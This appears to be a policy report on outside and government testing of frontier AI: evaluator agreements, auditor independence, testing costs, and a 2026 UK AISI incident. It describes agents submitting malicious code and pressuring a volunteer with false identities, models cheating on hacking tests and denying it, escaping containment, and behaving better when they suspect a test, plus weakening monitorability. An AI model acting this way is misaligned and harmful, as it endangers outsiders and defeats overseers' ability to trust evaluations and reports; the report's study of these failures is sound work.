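OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme it announced in November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, fell well short of that. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo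 has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

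Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in the most detail, so it is the easiest to compare with the others.

| | CAISI's 2026 agreements | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before and after release | During development and internal use | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Depth of access | Models, often with reduced safeguards | Internal tools, data and staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
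| Support from the company | Access to models | Free use of models, workspace and equipment, but no payment | Computing, equipment and workspace, but no payment |
| Publication | Terms not disclosed | No veto, but the company can remove confidential information | The company can request removals, and results on internal-only models stay private |

OpenAI also approves the staff whom Transluce sends. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can report publicly which requests for access the company refused. The right to report refusals is valuable to an assessor that can't compel access.

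OpenAI also has considerable influence over the agenda. In September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Allowing time to fix a flaw is normal in computer security, but choosing the areas is closer to the agenda-setting that worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. METR can still set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has agreed to let it study.

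Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside models during training, and its findings are mainly for them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly said no, but a company that might be bought by the firm it assesses has a material interest in staying on good terms with that firm.

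### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has only about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a lot of money. Gyges gives less weight to Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement whenever it likes.

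Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic and the extent of the redactions. Those disclosures are evidence against the claim that METR is no check at all. They don't rebut the point about social ties, which is the purest form of Kwak's theory, because METR's staff could be completely honest and still share Anthropic's view of which risks matter.

Most of these criticisms apply to government testers too. UK AISI recruits from the same small community, and a company can stop cooperating with it just as it can with METR. The institute's advantages are that taxpayers pay its staff and that a company that shut it out would have to explain why to a government. How much the second advantage helps depends on whether ministers care about the refusal.

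An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that dislikes an auditor's report won't be able to stop being audited. But Gujarat's factories were also legally required to get audits, and for years most of the reports were false. Annual audits will be much more useful if somebody other than the developer picks the auditor and checks a sample of the work.

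### Competing auditors or one state tester?

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against relying on one central regulator, because AI companies may become rich and powerful enough to dominate it, even without corruption. Other interests could capture it too. An established profession whose income AI threatens, for instance, has a reason to press the regulator to obstruct useful products. The paper proposes that the government license private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers who joined would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

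If private auditors competed to do the testing, a company or lobby would have to capture several of them instead of one agency. Private auditors can also pay more than a government department, so they may find it easier to hire good people. If one developed a better method, the others would be under pressure to improve theirs. A state tester may have no competitor whose work would reveal that its method is poor.

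Private auditors compete for the business of the companies they audit, so a developer that can choose among five auditors has a reason to choose the most lenient. Governments had this problem with private security laboratories, and Duflo and colleagues measured how bad it can get. A licensing authority could punish lax auditors, but only if it can recognise a lax audit. That takes staff who can test a model themselves, so the government still needs much of the expertise that private auditing was supposed to supply. Similarly, the FAA could withdraw the authority it had delegated to Boeing, but that power was little use while the agency didn't understand what Boeing's engineers had approved.

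Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with accounting standards, but an AI auditor often has to rely on judgement. Competition between auditors could then reward whoever is most reassuring, and a state tester could wrongly assume that its preferred method is right. Cotra would rather see more of the evidence published so that other people can argue about it.

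The Gujarat reforms suggest a way to keep several auditors without letting developers choose a lenient one. A public body could assign licensed auditors to developers at random, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and use its own tests to recheck a sample of their work. Auditors would then have to satisfy the public body instead of the developer. Random assignment would be harder in AI than among Gujarat's factories, because there are few frontier developers and few people qualified to assess them, and many of those people already know one another.

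## What does government testing of AI cost, and how can it fail?

The computing for a government test of an AI model can cost as little as a few thousand dollars, but people who can design the test, monitor it and check the results are harder to find. In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and the institute took up to three days to notice. Even a test that runs safely can give the wrong result, because models may cheat, score higher when given more computing power, or behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

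### What a test costs

AI developers usually charge by the token. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, an online summary of research on hacking tests, reports an average cost of about $10 per attempt, and a maximum of $60, when the model can use up to 50 million tokens. In one recent study, each model made five attempts at each of UK AISI's 71 short hacking tasks. At the average price, those 355 attempts would cost about $3,550 per model.

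Longer tasks cost more. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that would take a person an hour, and billions for a week's work. At the prices above, a billion tokens would cost between $200 and $1,200. Testing one model on ten week-long tasks, with five attempts at each, could therefore cost $10,000 to $60,000, or several times that if each attempt used several billion tokens.

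Governments had to build their AI testing staff almost from nothing. The AI Security Institute's first chair recalled that the department responsible had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Its budget also pays for work other than testing, such as the Alignment Project, which funds outside research and had raised £27 million by February 2026, including money from partners, according to the institute.

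Checking results takes a lot of staff time. The institute reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability tests it publishes, to check that cheating hasn't inflated the scores. In a recent study, one model did 475 runs. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each would need about four weeks. Scanning software such as Scout can shorten this work, but people still have to check its findings.

### The July 2026 incident

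UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Seven models made 122 runs. The institute gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. Both were normal practice in its cyber tests.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real, public software project. Within an hour of the alert, they stopped every run and isolated the machines. Later that day they disabled access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK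 security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

The institute then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions (actions outside the scope of the test) in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of affected Mythos 5 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
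|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, from Anthropic | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to pressure a volunteer who maintained the software project to accept its code. The volunteer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents.

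The institute had given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of their sandbox. Some of the instructions were faulty and led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within its limits. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs that they could have completed properly. Nobody had told the agents what they weren't allowed to do online or built a monitor to watch the test as it ran.

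The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough as models improved. It also had a warning from an earlier test, which it described in a study of cheating published a week before the alert. A model given a faulty, impossible task had run code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The institute responded by strengthening those systems, but this didn't protect outsiders that an agent might target next.

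It disclosed the July incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it, in a public summary and a 35-page technical report. By then it had told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with the company to notify affected users and remove what the agents had left behind.

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised that, before resuming them, it would control internet access more tightly, monitor tests in real time and review how it designs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that the institute had made all three changes, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most of its testing. One faulty test had interrupted some of the institute's most important work for about two months, which was probably a bigger loss than the money spent on computing.

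### Who reviews a state tester?

The institute began by investigating itself. It also worked with Anthropic, and a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts. Both published their findings on 23 October. Anthropic could contribute knowledge of its model, but it had an interest in whether people blamed the model or the test.

The institute announced in August that METR would carry out an independent review, and by October it was sharing the transcripts with METR (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). METR is well qualified and has shown at Anthropic that it will publicly disagree with its host. But it runs its own tests on Inspect, UK AISI's software, and has a team working inside the company whose model took 17 of the 19 actions. The institute also chose METR as its reviewer and was settling the scope of the review with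 it. An inspector general, like the one who audited the EPA after the Volkswagen scandal, can audit an agency without its invitation.

It is also unclear who would have to pay if such a test did real damage. The institute is part of a government department, so a British victim would probably sue the department. People in Britain can sue the government for its employees' negligence much as they would sue a private employer, but the British government might have immunity if a victim sued in another country. A victim might also try to sue the developer, which had let the institute switch off the safety filters.

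A court would then have to decide whether the staff had taken reasonable care, and experts disagree about that. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, as saying "You just don't test without monitoring." It also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, calling the test "good science and reasonable practice", though he agreed that a purpose-built monitor should have been running from the start. The institute has admitted that it was slow to reconsider the risk, which would help a claimant. The institute's best defence would be that other testers worked in the same way. Martin thinks clearer civil liability could help prevent failures like this one.

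### Developers had accidents too

In the institute's defense, the companies did no better in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told in the tests that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face. At Meta, a testing error gave a model internet access, and the model used it to exploit a weakness at another company.

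This is good evidence that private testers would not have avoided the problem, but it is a weaker defence of the institute's own decisions. As Martin pointed out, Anthropic's and Meta's models got online by accident and OpenAI's found a way out, whereas UK AISI connected its agents on purpose. In his view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the agents. An institute that advises others on safe testing should arguably have been the first to monitor its agents.

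The institute deserves credit for disclosing the incident within a week and for including embarrassing details such as the faulty instructions, though it might not have been able to keep the incident quiet, because the software's maintainer had seen the code and GitHub had to remove it. OpenAI and Anthropic had also published their own incidents only days before. Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected the companies of using these disclosures to advertise how powerful their models were. The institute has no product to sell, so its account is easier to believe, but it too gains importance if people think AI is dangerous.

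### Models that cheat

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published a week before the incident was discovered, defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The institute looked at capture-the-flag hacking tests, whose rules allow a model to attack the target but not, for example, the computer that runs the test. Another AI model read the full record of each run and flagged rule-breaking. Researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cheating they had found by hand to estimate how much it missed.

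All five models in the study tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

- GPT-5.4: 14.1% (67 of 475 runs)
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

The true rates could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. With about 475 runs each, the 1.5-point gap between the first two could easily be chance. The institute found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and thinks a model's training matters more than its capability.

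When asked whether they had cheated, the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal cheating either. For Opus 4.7, 87% of the cheating actions had no reasoning attached, because that model controls when it writes any.

Cheating makes a pass mark hard to apply. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, gets the answers to another 14 by cheating and fails the remaining 46. Its score is 54% if the tester counts the cheated tasks as passes and 40% if they count as failures. If the tester discards them, it is 40 out of 86, or 47%. With a threshold of 50%, the model passes only if the cheated tasks count as passes. None of the three scores is clearly right, because nobody knows how many of the 14 tasks the model could have solved without cheating.

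UK AISI believes that no undetected cheating has affected its published results, but cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheating is also worth reporting when the score is accurate, because a company would want to know that an agent breaks rules to finish a job.

### Scores that rise with the budget

A tester has to decide how long a model may keep trying. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how this limit affects scores by testing six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit many answers per attempt. It learned whether each answer was correct in half of the attempts and got no useful feedback in the other half. The table shows how much the average score rose when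 the limit increased from the highest one in common use.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | New limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
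| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of the benchmark's problems. Gains on the two software benchmarks were small because the limits were already generous. HealthBench scores, however, barely moved even with more than 600 times as many tokens. Extra computing seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and medical advice is harder to check that way.

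Hacking is easy to check, since an attack either works or doesn't. One of UK AISI's measures of hacking ability is a model's "time horizon". A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The best models had an estimated time horizon of about 2 hours when they could use up to 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when they could use up to 50 million. Models completed the institute's 20-hour simulated attack, The Last Ones, only when they had at least 30 million tokens.

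If a government restricted any model with a time horizon above 8 hours, a model could pass when tested with the smaller token budget and fail with the larger one. Tests with low budgets also understate progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper when models were tested with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

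The AI Security Institute notes that limits on tokens and time keep tests affordable and comparable. A single limit was reasonable when extra computing rarely changed a result, but testers should now try several and report whether the score was still rising at the largest. If it was, the score shows only the minimum that the model can do. If the score levelled off well before the largest limit, a low score is more reassuring, although a different method might still raise it.

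### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise an emissions test. AI models can recognise tests without being programmed to, and testers can't easily tell how much this affects the results.

UK AISI ran into this problem when it investigated its own incident. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the moment before the agent submitted its code, this time in a simulation with no internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes indicating that the software's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model continued with the attack every time, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

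Yet when interrupted and asked about the same situation, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It would therefore have passed a safety test that relied on questions, even though it failed in practice.

They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four, which included Anthropic's newer models, each did so in 1% or less.

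The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in a test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the apparent progress meant that the later models were better behaved or better at spotting a test. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

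Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were made up. If it thought no real person could be affected, its 32% might overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence, partly because some models also claim to be in a simulation while doing real work. Mythos 5, for example, called a real person simulated and had poor reasons for thinking so.

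The problem is getting worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour. A model that would misbehave in 20% of real situations, but never when it suspects a test, would misbehave in only 0.8% of test runs if it suspected a test in 96% of them. A tester who ran 100 scenarios would expect less than one failure and would probably pass the model.

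Nobody knows whether Mythos 5.2 behaves like that. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity with tools that partly reveal what it is computing, and had another model score each test transcript. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to influence something the model chose to do, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the influence was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results for the influence.

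A failure is therefore usually more informative than a pass. If a model attacks an outsider in a simulation, testers learn that it can do so and sometimes will, whereas good behaviour may only mean that the model detected the test.

Testers could rely less on the verdict if they could watch models closely after release, but that is becoming harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read.

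This also affects the institute's own safety, since real-time monitoring was one of the three changes it made after July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* quotes the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, as warning that detecting such incidents afterwards won't be enough. The tighter internet controls should be more dependable than the monitoring, because they can block a connection without anyone working out why the agent attempted it.
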